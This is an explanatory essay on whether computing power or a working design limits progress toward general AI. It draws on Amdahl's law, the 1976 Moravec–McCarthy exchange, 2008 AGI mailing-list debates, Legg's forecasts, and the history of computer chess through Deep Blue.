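# Computing power or a working design: what limits progress toward general intelligence

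## The question, and how an idea in AI gets tested

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have argued for half a century about what holds it back. Any AI system needs a design, which is the method by which it works and learns, including its architecture and training procedure. It also needs a machine to run on, and compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Some researchers think the field lacks a working design and that money for machines will follow once someone has one. Others think compute limits progress, because people find designs by trying them out on machines. Hans Moravec and John McCarthy took opposite sides of this argument at Stanford in the 1970s.

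### Two claims that can both be true

The strongest form of the design claim starts from the observation that a good method usually shows some promise even on a small or slow machine. Investors and governments then pay for bigger machines, so a shortage of compute lasts a few years at most. But a field without a working method gets little from any amount of hardware.

Recent AI financing fits this account fairly well. The largest AI companies now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic by the research organization Epoch AI, nevertheless concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that rising revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI add compute faster than the world as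 a whole. Successful companies can do this for a while because buying a larger share of the existing machines is quicker than enlarging the world's stock. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leading companies hold a much larger share of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as total production does.

The turnaround claim concerns an earlier stage. Turnaround time is how long a researcher waits between starting a test and seeing its result. Researchers can rarely work out from theory which design will work, so they build and test guesses, most of which fail. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for AI developers, Andrew Ng (2022) writes that even experienced researchers usually try "many dozens of ideas" before they find a satisfactory one, and that progress depends on how fast they can repeat this cycle. If that is right,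 a slow machine delays the discovery of the design itself, which has to happen before investors can pay to scale it up.

The two claims are compatible, because the design claim is about what happens after a success and the turnaround claim is about what happens before it. A partial success can also fund the machine on which people find the next idea. The real disagreement is over whether the search was short of computing power or ideas. Faster machines would have brought the discovery forward if researchers had plenty of good ideas and waited months to test each one, but would have done very little if researchers already had fast machines and no idea worth testing. In his letter *Iteration in AI Development*, Ng writes that it makes sense to decide by experiment when several options are open and the best one is hard to know beforehand, and when experiments return data quickly. The turnaround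 claim is strongest when there are several such options but experiments are still slow.

### One design cycle

A design cycle is one round of having an idea, building it, running it and learning from the result. For example, a researcher might suspect that a network that learns to recognize cats in photographs would make fewer mistakes with one more layer of processing. The researcher writes the code, or has an AI system write it, and starts a training run, the computation in which a model learns from data. During the run, the machine processes examples, measures the model's errors and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating these steps many times.

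The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ten days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total doesn't show how long the calculation took, since a machine ten times faster would do the same amount in one day. Speed matters because a researcher who gets a result the next morning can follow up a hunch while it is fresh, instead of having to plan around a month's delay.

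If the new network does better, the researcher still has to find out whether the extra layer was the reason. The standard method is an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a design to see what that part contributes. Here the researcher trains the network again without the layer, keeping everything else the same, so testing a single idea may well take two or more training runs.

Judging a result can be slow even when the computer is fast. Ng describes a team with no fixed measure of success, which has to build each new cat classifier into its app and use the app for a few hours to judge whether the classifier has improved. Such a team might never notice a rise in accuracy from 95.0 to 95.1 percent. On a fixed set of 10,000 test photographs, that rise means ten more classified correctly, which a program can count immediately. Ng thinks much of a system's progress comes from accumulating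 dozens of gains this small, so a team that cannot detect them wastes a good part of its computation.

Anthropic divides the same work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea). Everything except the run itself has to wait for a person or, increasingly, an AI system to do it.

### A worked example

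Suppose a cycle takes 15 days. The researcher spends 5 of them thinking, coding and reading results, and the machine runs for the other 10.

| Change | Thinking (days) | Running (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 15 | 1 | |
| Machine ten times faster | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Thinker ten times faster | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
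| Both ten times faster | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | no limit |

The last column shows what would happen if the improved part took no time at all. With an infinitely fast machine the researcher still needs 5 days, so the cycle shrinks to a third at best. With an infinitely fast thinker the machine still needs 10. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If one part of a job takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

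1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster, and the gain can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

Programmers know the effect from daily work. After each change to a large program, the computer has to compile it (translate it into instructions the machine can execute) and then test it. Thinking and typing faster helps a programmer get more done only until the day consists of waiting for the compiler and the tests.

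A faster machine helps more in this example only because running takes up two thirds of the cycle. With 10 days of thinking and 5 of running, the results would swap. The balance also changes once the faster machine has cut the cycle to 6 days. Thinking then takes up 5 of them, so a thinker ten times faster would speed up the cycle by a factor of 4, compared with 1.43 before. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad ones, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

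Something close to the ten-times-faster thinker may now exist. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that AI tools let Anthropic's researchers do about ten days' work in one, but that the company's AI capabilities are advancing only about twice as fast. Part of the reason is that the researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. A few months earlier, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had guessed that a 3.5-fold gain per researcher would be enough to double the pace of progress. Under Amdahl's formula, researchers' work would take up about 56 percent of the cycle by Cotra's estimate and 70 percent by Kwa's. This is only a loose reading, since both writers are considering more than a single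 cycle, and economists' formulas also let labor partly replace compute.

The time it takes to find a design is the length of a cycle multiplied by the number of cycles, and Amdahl's law limits only how much each cycle can be shortened. A researcher who needs 12 tests where a colleague needs 36 finishes in a third of the time on the same machine. In an example from Ng, a member of the cat team wants to spend a month adding software to handle dogs better. Someone looks through 100 of the classifier's mistakes, which takes less than two hours, and finds that only 5 are dogs. The month's work could remove about 5 percent of the errors at most, so the team can drop the idea without running a test.

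The same issue comes up in arguments about how far AI could speed up AI research. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion, one participant imagines AI that is far better than people at most research activities but gives little help with ten of them. If those ten make up at least 1 percent of the workload, research can speed up by at most a factor of 100. The participant grants that choosing experiments very well could make up for some of the delay. How much is an empirical question, and people who expect a lot from better thinking tend to give high estimates.

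### Faster clocks and more processors

A machine can become "ten times faster" through a faster clock or more processors. A faster clock shortens every test because the processor carries out each step in less time. More processors let a laboratory run more tests at once, but they shorten a single test only to the extent that its steps can run at the same time.

Amdahl described this second case in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs managed data, and they seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a machine built for one purpose might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. However many processors a machine has, a sequential share of 20 percent limits the speedup to fivefold, and a share of 13 percent limits it to a little over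 sevenfold. These figures match Amdahl's stated limit of five to seven times.

According to *Moore's Law*, a course page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, someone who needed a tenfold gain would have had to wait six to eight years to get it from a single processor, but could get it the same day from ten systems if the work could be divided among them. In the 2000s clock speeds largely stopped climbing, and chip makers began putting more processors side by side. Most of the growth in compute since then has come from adding processors.

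In the worked example, suppose that 90 percent of the training run can be split among ten processors. The run then takes 1.9 days, compared with 1 day on a processor with a tenfold faster clock, and the whole cycle takes 6.9 days. Neural network training splits well because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a machine can do many of those multiplications at the same time. But each adjustment of the model still has to wait for the one before it. Researchers can also change a network's design to suit the machine. Older language networks processed a text one word after another, while the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all the words of a training passage together.

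Extra machines can also run separate tests, but the time this saves depends on whether the researcher waits for each result. Suppose the researcher starts a new idea as soon as the last one is running. Two ordinary machines can then get through ten ideas in 60 days, the same time one machine ten times faster takes if the researcher waits for every result. More machines don't help unless more people, or faster ones, supply ideas. The first result also arrives only on day 15, when the researcher has already settled on two further ideas without it. This hardly matters if the ideas are independent of each other, but if each good idea grows out of the last result, ten slow machines are a poor substitute for one fast one.

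### Running, training and searching

Arguments about whether AI has "enough compute" often fail to distinguish three uses of it. The search for a design uses compute on every test, including those that fail. Training the chosen design uses compute, and so does running it each time someone asks it a question. If the search in the worked example took 36 tests, it used 360 days of machine time, and training the successful design once more at the same size would take 10 days.

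*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's account of a talk given with Carl Shulman, sets out a "hardware argument" that shows why the distinction matters. In this argument, steady improvement in chips leads to cheap processors as powerful as the human brain by, say, 2040, and these lead to human-level AI within another 30 years. The first step would supply enough compute to run a mind, but the second requires somebody to find the design, which having the hardware doesn't provide. Cheap processors would help mainly by speeding up the search, which is the turnaround claim again.

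Recent economic models make similar distinctions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "compute" for what it takes to run AI systems that do research, and treats training and experiments as separate uses. Experiment compute, which is used to test ideas, complicates the turnaround claim because tests can grow. If researchers respond to a machine ten times faster by running tests ten times larger, they wait as long as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls it unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

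### Four questions for each case

History can help to settle how much each claim explains, provided that every case faces the same four questions.

1. Did the design exist before the machine on which it succeeded? A design that sat unused for years points to a shortage of compute. If fast enough machines were already there and the design came late, which is known as a hardware overhang, then the design was what was missing.
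2. How long did one test take, and how much of the cycle was waiting?
3. Did faster machines change which ideas people found, or did they only make known ideas work better? The turnaround claim needs the former.
4. How soon did bigger machines follow success? The design claim needs the answer to be a few years, and preferably less.

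## Raw power or better programs: the disputes of 1976 and 2008

As a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1970s, Hans Moravec worked on programs that judge distance from pairs of pictures. The laboratory's main computer, a PDP-10 that cost about a million dollars, was far too slow to run them in real time. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that a shortage of computing power was holding back AI as a whole. John McCarthy, Moravec's advisor and one of the founders of the field, replied within three weeks with a page of comments.

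### How slow the PDP-10 was

Moravec started from vision, because physiologists already understood some of the calculations that nerve cells near the eye perform. A typical one subtracts the average surrounding brightness from each point of an image, which makes edges stand out. The human visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so Moravec assumed that the cortex performs a thousand operations on every image. An image has about a million points, one for each fiber of the optic nerve, and the eye handles about ten images per second. Human vision therefore performs 10,000 operations per second, each covering a million points.

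On the PDP-10, a carefully hand-coded program took at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million points is about 16 times as many, so the same operation on a picture that size would take 160 seconds, and the machine could do only one at a time. That put it behind human vision by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec lowered his estimate of the gap to about 100,000 because a general-purpose computer can skip operations on parts of a picture where they would add nothing.

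A separate estimate for the whole nervous system gave about the same result. Moravec treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar count, the PDP-10 managed at most 27 million, about a millionth as much. Moravec admitted that some of the assumptions behind this estimate, such as that brains use their neurons efficiently, were open to attack.

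Moravec predicted that the gap would close in about ten years. A laboratory buying in quantity could get small computers, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, for $1,000 apiece, or a thousand for a million dollars. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper over the next five years and another 10 times cheaper over the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines. Much of his essay is a plan for connecting and programming them.

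### Power as a way to find programs

According to the essay, most AI problems already had brute-force solutions, which find the answer through large amounts of calculation, and these went unused only because machines were too slow. Researchers instead spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, sometimes with no evidence that any existed. With more computing power, they could run the impractical schemes, compare them by experiment and use the results to find improvements.

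Moravec compared AI research to the development of flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early inventors such as Samuel Langley, who built steam-powered aircraft, struggled because their engines were weak for their weight. With enough power, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can best refine a wing once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. The comparison works if AI researchers already have something like a bad aeroplane, a rough design that does a little of the job and would do more with more power. It doesn't help a researcher whose program is wrong, because a faster machine won't correct the program's answers.

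The essay also points out that a faster machine can reduce programming time by letting the researcher write slower programs. A program in Lisp, then the main language of AI research, took much less time to write than tightly written machine code, but needed 10 to 100 times as much computing if the computer interpreted it step by step. Suppose, in the earlier example of a 15-day cycle, that the machine becomes 100 times faster and the researcher gives up a factor of ten of this to work in Lisp, which halves the five days of thinking and coding. The cycle then takes 3.5 days, which is below the earlier limit of 5 because that limit assumed thinking and coding time stayed the same.

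Moravec's plan for a computer with many processors needed this kind of experiment. Simulating the machine on an ordinary computer would be so slow that researchers could try only trivial programs, and they would learn little about real ones. Moravec expected even careful software designs for the new machine to look naive once people had used it, and he thought building a moderate-sized version was a better use of researchers' time.

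At the end of the essay, Moravec complains that influential researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where they would first discover the laws of intelligence and then easily build the machines. Moravec thought the problems were mostly ones of engineering and scale, and that people had stopped saying the machines were too small partly because they feared for their funding.

### McCarthy's comments

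McCarthy began *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) by doubting the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

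In his next comment, McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. This is consistent with his opening, because a PDP-10 might be able to run an intelligent program that nobody could find by working on a PDP-10. But it means he disagreed with Moravec mainly about what it would take to run a mind, and much less about what would help people find the design.

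Some people still believe that modest hardware could run a mind. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concludes that one ordinary gaming graphics card would probably be enough for AI at human level and human speed. But a current card performs well over ten million times as many operations per second as a PDP-10, so even this estimate exceeds the computing power Moravec was asking for in 1976.

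Several of McCarthy's comments are about animals. Moravec had argued that intelligence can't be very hard to build, since evolution produced it separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. McCarthy called it a fallacy to favor neural nets because animals have them, since engineers can build designs that evolution can't reach. But he wondered whether Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones. He also wanted evidence that squid use their light displays to communicate, and called a passage about intelligent conflict between squid and sperm whales "far out". Moravec had doubted that modern humans are individually the most intelligent animals, and McCarthy thought they probably are. McCarthy also noted that evolution seems to have spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms.

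McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism but ended with his most damaging criticism, that its claim about known brute-force solutions was "simply false". He used Moravec's own figures to propose a test. If vision applies a thousand operations to each image, and each operation takes a PDP-10 160 seconds, the machine could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy thought Moravec should have allowed a larger saving for operations the machine could skip, but the calculation was feasible even without it. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision should have been able to demonstrate it.

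This is a good objection. A robot needs speed to see a chair in time to avoid it, but a correct program gives the same answer on a slow machine. Memory was a difficulty, since a million-point picture in 256 shades of gray would have filled most of the PDP-10's main memory. Still, if somebody had known which thousand operations to apply, and in what order, one long run should have shown it. No such demonstration followed, most likely because nobody knew. Moravec had estimated how much calculation vision needs, but he had no design specifying what to calculate.

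The argument about experiments still holds, however. Nine hours is a tolerable wait for one picture, but finding the right thousand operations requires trying many candidates on many pictures. Testing one candidate on 100 pictures would have taken 37 days on a KL-10 with no other users. McCarthy's figures therefore show both that people knew less about vision than Moravec claimed and that they could have learned more by experiment only slowly.

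### Thirty years at one MIPS

In the 1976 essay, Moravec called AI's results "embarrassingly sparse" even though computers had been improving tenfold every five years, which could easily mean that power wasn't the problem. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained the sparse results by arguing that very little of the improvement had reached AI researchers. Computer power in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

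| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Stanford got a 1.5 MIPS KL-10 in the late 1970s, but as a gift from the manufacturer, whose machine the laboratory had helped to design. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a draft book chapter, writes that the money available for each machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. The number of machines also grew, and Moravec (1998), in a chart caption in *The big freeze*, says this "dilution" absorbed the gains. Laboratories had in effect used progress in hardware to give more people a computer of the same speed. The main visible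 exception was chess, for which computer companies lent their best machines.

After 1990 there were no much cheaper computers to buy, and the power available to individual programs began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec reported that machines were suddenly reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. At about 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. This is some evidence that faster machines changed which designs people used, though it doesn't show that nobody had thought of learning from examples before.

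Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, questioned how far the pattern extends. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved with the hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by how much knowledge a program contained, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on those to follow computer speed. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought, but agreed that a mind needs vast accumulated knowledge as well as speed. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical steps its machines would perform per second, but had achieved little.

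Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain also kept changing. In the later version, he compared the retina with robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how the estimate and the expected date changed.

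| When | Operations per second | Basis | Machine expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 1 trillion | switching in brains and circuits | a million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

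Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, counted connections in the cortex and got about 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Neurons vs. Transistors (IA vs. AI)*, guessed ten times more. He also observed that the available hardware shapes the software people design, and that they would know much better what an AI needs after the first version failed. Without a working design, nobody could settle the number. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, still described two possibilities, that brain-sized hardware quickly leads to human-level AI or that it hardly matters.

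### Machines that researchers could not use

Much faster computers existed during the thirty years when the typical AI researcher's machine ran at 1 MIPS, and Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the speed of that machine or of the fastest one any researcher had. Moravec replied that AI researchers could rarely use the fast ones. Nearly all supercomputers were at laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, and all the money AI had spent on computing over decades couldn't have bought and maintained one. By the early 2000s several supercomputers met Moravec's estimate from the 1980s, but none was available for robotics.

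Access to a powerful computer was not always enough either. A few AI laboratories received a Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors. During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS. The workstation on Moravec's desk provided 20, and two of those would have been cheaper and easier to use. Special-purpose computers for vision usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary machines offered the same power for less money.

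Even PDP-10 users got only part of the machine's power. In 1976 Moravec rated it at no more than 10 million bits per second. Sharing it with other people reduced this to about a million for each user, and running a program through an interpreter could leave 10,000, a thousandth of the full rate. So when a design succeeds only years after a fast enough computer existed, it is worth asking who had that computer, for how many hours, and whether they could program it.

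Money was the main cause of the shortage, but Moravec also listed a smaller one, which was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more power. People who think they lack ideas have little reason to fight for a bigger machine, so the belief that the field lacked ideas rather than power probably helped keep its computers small.

Hanson argued that if computing power sets the pace, as Moravec believed, a government could, oddly, speed up AI by dismissing most of the researchers and giving their machines to the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs a million times the power of one original workstation. Each researcher would have that much power in year 20. If ten researchers had the whole computing budget, each would have a machine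 a hundred times more powerful and could run such a program in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model left out how many trials success would take and how that number depended on machines and people.

### The $33,000 test bed

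By 2008 an ordinary computer was thousands of times faster than a PDP-10, and people were having much the same argument. In late June, Ed Porter posted *WHAT SORT OF HARDWARE $33K AND $850K BUYS TODAY* (2008) to the AGI mailing list, where researchers and enthusiasts discussed artificial general intelligence. Porter estimated that $33,000 would buy a server with 16 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and that about $850,000 would buy 24 of these connected together, with 3 terabytes of memory in total. Porter hoped that tens or hundreds of student projects would soon be using such machines, many with OpenCog, an open-source framework for building general AI.

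Porter compared the cluster with a rat's brain. A rat's cortex has about 60 million neurons with perhaps 10,000 connections each, or 600 billion connections in total, so the cluster could store 5 bytes for each connection. Speed was a bigger problem. Porter had in mind designs that store knowledge as a network of linked concepts and pass activity from each concept to its neighbors. This is slow because linked concepts are scattered across the computer's memory. The cluster could pass activity across about 3.8 billion links per second. If each neuron fires once a second, the rat's cortex does this 600 billion times per second, so the cluster would run at around 1/200 of the rat's speed.

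Another kind of program would make the gap far smaller. If the computer stored the connections as large tables and read them in order, the cluster could handle up to 192 billion entries per second, about a third of the rat's rate, although Porter warned that gaps in the tables could slow this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Porter thought that thinking in terms of tables would be too constraining while people were still exploring designs. That preference was reasonable, but the same machine was either nearly fast enough or far too slow depending on the program, so "enough compute" can only be defined for a particular design.

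On June 28 Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, objected to Porter's optimism. Porter believed that good designs already existed, including Novamente, a system led by Ben Goertzel that was closely related to OpenCog. He thought that once more people had powerful hardware, they could quickly build the parts they understood and use them as test beds for the rest. Loosemore replied that the problem was knowing how to do it, and that people had said the same thing as Porter every year since 1970 with no better justification than a belief that it would work.

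Porter answered that the earlier promises had assumed far too little hardware. As a student in 1970, Porter had concluded that human-level AI would need many terabytes of memory, which researchers still couldn't afford in 2008. Loosemore asked what that conclusion was based on, and whether Porter had ever calculated even the number of concepts in a human brain. Porter admitted that nobody knew how to build all the parts or make them work together automatically. This is a significant admission, because getting the parts to work together may well be most of the design.

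The failures before 1990 on Loosemore's list are weak evidence. People were making the promise on machines of roughly constant speed, so those failures can't show that faster machines wouldn't have helped. The failures after 1990 are stronger evidence, because researchers' machines became hundreds of times faster and no general AI appeared. But Porter's defense could excuse almost any failure, since one can always say that the machine was still too small, and Moravec's rising estimates of the brain's computing power had made that easier to say.

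### Who would pay

Porter's prices also raised the question of where the money would come from. In November 2007 Loosemore had told the list that no project could prove in advance that its design would lead to general AI, and that investors who insisted on such proof would never get it. Another member replied that a sound AI business could find money quite easily in the current market, but that its founders had to convince others as well as themselves. The design claim depends on this being roughly true, and on a design showing promise while it is still small, which Loosemore thought might be impossible.

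Others were less worried about hardware. Hixson (2001), in *Hawking on AI dominance*, a message to another mailing list, priced a starter system of 25 processors at about $25,000 and felt fairly certain that "when the software is ready, hardware won't be the problem". The remark was mostly about falling prices, and Hixson wasn't sure that anyone could afford 125 machines if the job required them.

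Goertzel, who had long been trying to raise money, stated most clearly that success would attract funding. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, complained that paying for Novamente out of consulting work was "massively" too slow. Goertzel's *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) budgets for 33 people over five years, at about $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with an office and a "powerful arsenal of hardware". For this $25 million, Goertzel expected to build an "AGI toddler", an AI with roughly the abilities of a small child. Some wealthy people were interested but wanted more confidence that the project would succeed. Goertzel concluded that raising the money would take an astonishing demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik" that would make the world take the field seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. Such a demonstration would bring in money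 for OpenCog and many other projects, but Goertzel didn't know how to produce it without substantial funding.

Computers were a small part of this problem. Hardware and office together came to about a seventh of the budget, and Goertzel thought existing computers were good enough. The project was short of programmers. Goertzel had been refining the design since about 1996, and a previous company with 45 researchers had closed in 2001. By 2010 programmers had implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design. Beyond the basic framework, they had mostly built the parts Novamente needed for its commercial work. Investors were looking at a plan and some components, far from the small working system that the design claim assumes.

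Novamente kept paying for a little OpenCog work through such projects, and OpenCog expected to fund a handful of full-time people for two years. The work did not produce a Sputnik, but Goertzel never got the team the plan called for in those years, so this is weak evidence about whether the design would have worked with that team.

Porter had also pointed to layered neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. One of them recognized handwritten digits using layers of 2,000, 500 and 1,000 artificial neurons, and Hinton had found a practical way to train networks of that size. Loosemore asked sarcastically whether the method would extend to everything a thinking system has to recognize, in natural scenes as well as on prepared images. The 2008 network was far from able to do this, but later neural networks did succeed on natural images and now underlie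 the leading AI systems, though training methods have changed a great deal. These networks multiply large tables of numbers, which is also the kind of calculation that Porter's cluster handled best.

### Legg on the hunt for algorithms

A year and a half after that exchange, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, took a position between the two sides. He wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a yearly review of predictions, that computer power is "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether general AI is possible, and that the main question is whether people can find the right algorithms. This is close to McCarthy's view, but Legg added that more power helps people search for those algorithms and allows the algorithms to be less efficient once found. Moravec had made both points in 1976.

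Legg thought that neuroscientists were unlikely to explain the cortex soon enough to help, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could play the cortex's role. One candidate was the deep belief network, a type of layered network that Hinton was developing. Legg thought roughly human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. When a reader mentioned that the AGI list was still quarreling about how to fund the work, Legg answered that most of the AGI researchers he knew were almost absent from the internet and avoided the term in their papers for fear of seeming like cranks.

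Legg also had a recent example of how more computing power could speed up the search. Researchers had found that graphics cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. A gain of that size would cut the ten-day run in the 15-day example to less than two and a half hours.

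## Computer chess: a known design on ever faster machines

While most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, the best chess programs ran on some of the fastest computers in the world. They also shared a basic design, which the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Chess up to 1997 therefore shows fairly well what happens when a known design runs on faster and faster machines.

### Searching the tree of moves

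A program of Shannon's kind tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and so on. These continuations form a tree, and one move by either player is called a ply. The program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of plies and scores each position it has reached, usually in units of a pawn's value. It then works backwards from these scores, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and assuming that its opponent will choose the lowest. Finally, it plays the move with the highest resulting score.

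A position offers about 40 moves, so searching one ply deeper would multiply the work by about 40. Alpha-beta pruning, which came several years after Shannon's proposal, avoids most of this extra work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer another move by winning the queen for nothing. It can drop that second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program examines good moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, and each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6.

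Another refinement, quiescence search, keeps following captures past the normal limit so that the program doesn't score a position in the middle of an exchange. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which this was as good as searching four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplied the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies could multiply it by a thousand, so the better design could match a machine hundreds of times faster. By the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 had combined these methods, and Hsu regarded all later chess machines as its clones "in one way or another".

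After that, speed brought fairly predictable gains. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had versions of the chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. The version that searched three plies scored only 4 out of 20 against the one that searched four. At that time, doubling the speed added about 100 Elo points and searching an extra ply added about 250, although the gains shrank above a rating of 2000. Thompson later recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

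Hsu wanted to see what would happen to a machine like Belle if it became a thousand times faster. His team built Deep Thought, which reached grandmaster strength in 1988. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. Its basic search reached about 12 plies, as Thompson had estimated, and it followed the most forcing lines to about 40 plies.

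### Why chess got the machines

Bell Laboratories built Belle, Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer, and IBM spent three years designing the first Deep Blue chip. Moravec thought the prestige of chess attracted the computer companies. He also mentions oil exploration and intelligence gathering as uses of very large machines, and their results could justify the expense.

In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. He also recalled telling a manager at DARPA, the US military research agency, in the 1970s how a student's chess program could help with recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

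Chess also had a design that visibly improved on faster machines. A company could roughly predict how a chess machine a thousand times faster would play, but nobody could make a similar prediction for vision. This supports the design claim's account of funding, although the funded work took a while to produce a machine. Deep Blue first played a match against Kasparov in 1996, eight years after Deep Thought's success.

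Kasparov won that match. The score was level after four games, but he had found Deep Blue's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone wasn't enough. For the rematch, the team put more chess knowledge on the chip and made it possible to change the weight of each feature between games. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but spent the time on chess knowledge instead. The 1997 machine was still about twice as fast as the 1996 one, so we can't tell from its victory whether the added speed or the added knowledge mattered more.

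### New programs on old machines

Later programs make it possible to separate the effect of the machine from that of the method. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that uses the same kind of search as Deep Blue. Hippke limited how many positions the program could examine, ran thousands of games pitting it against slower copies of itself and older programs, and used old speed tests to match each limit to a real computer.

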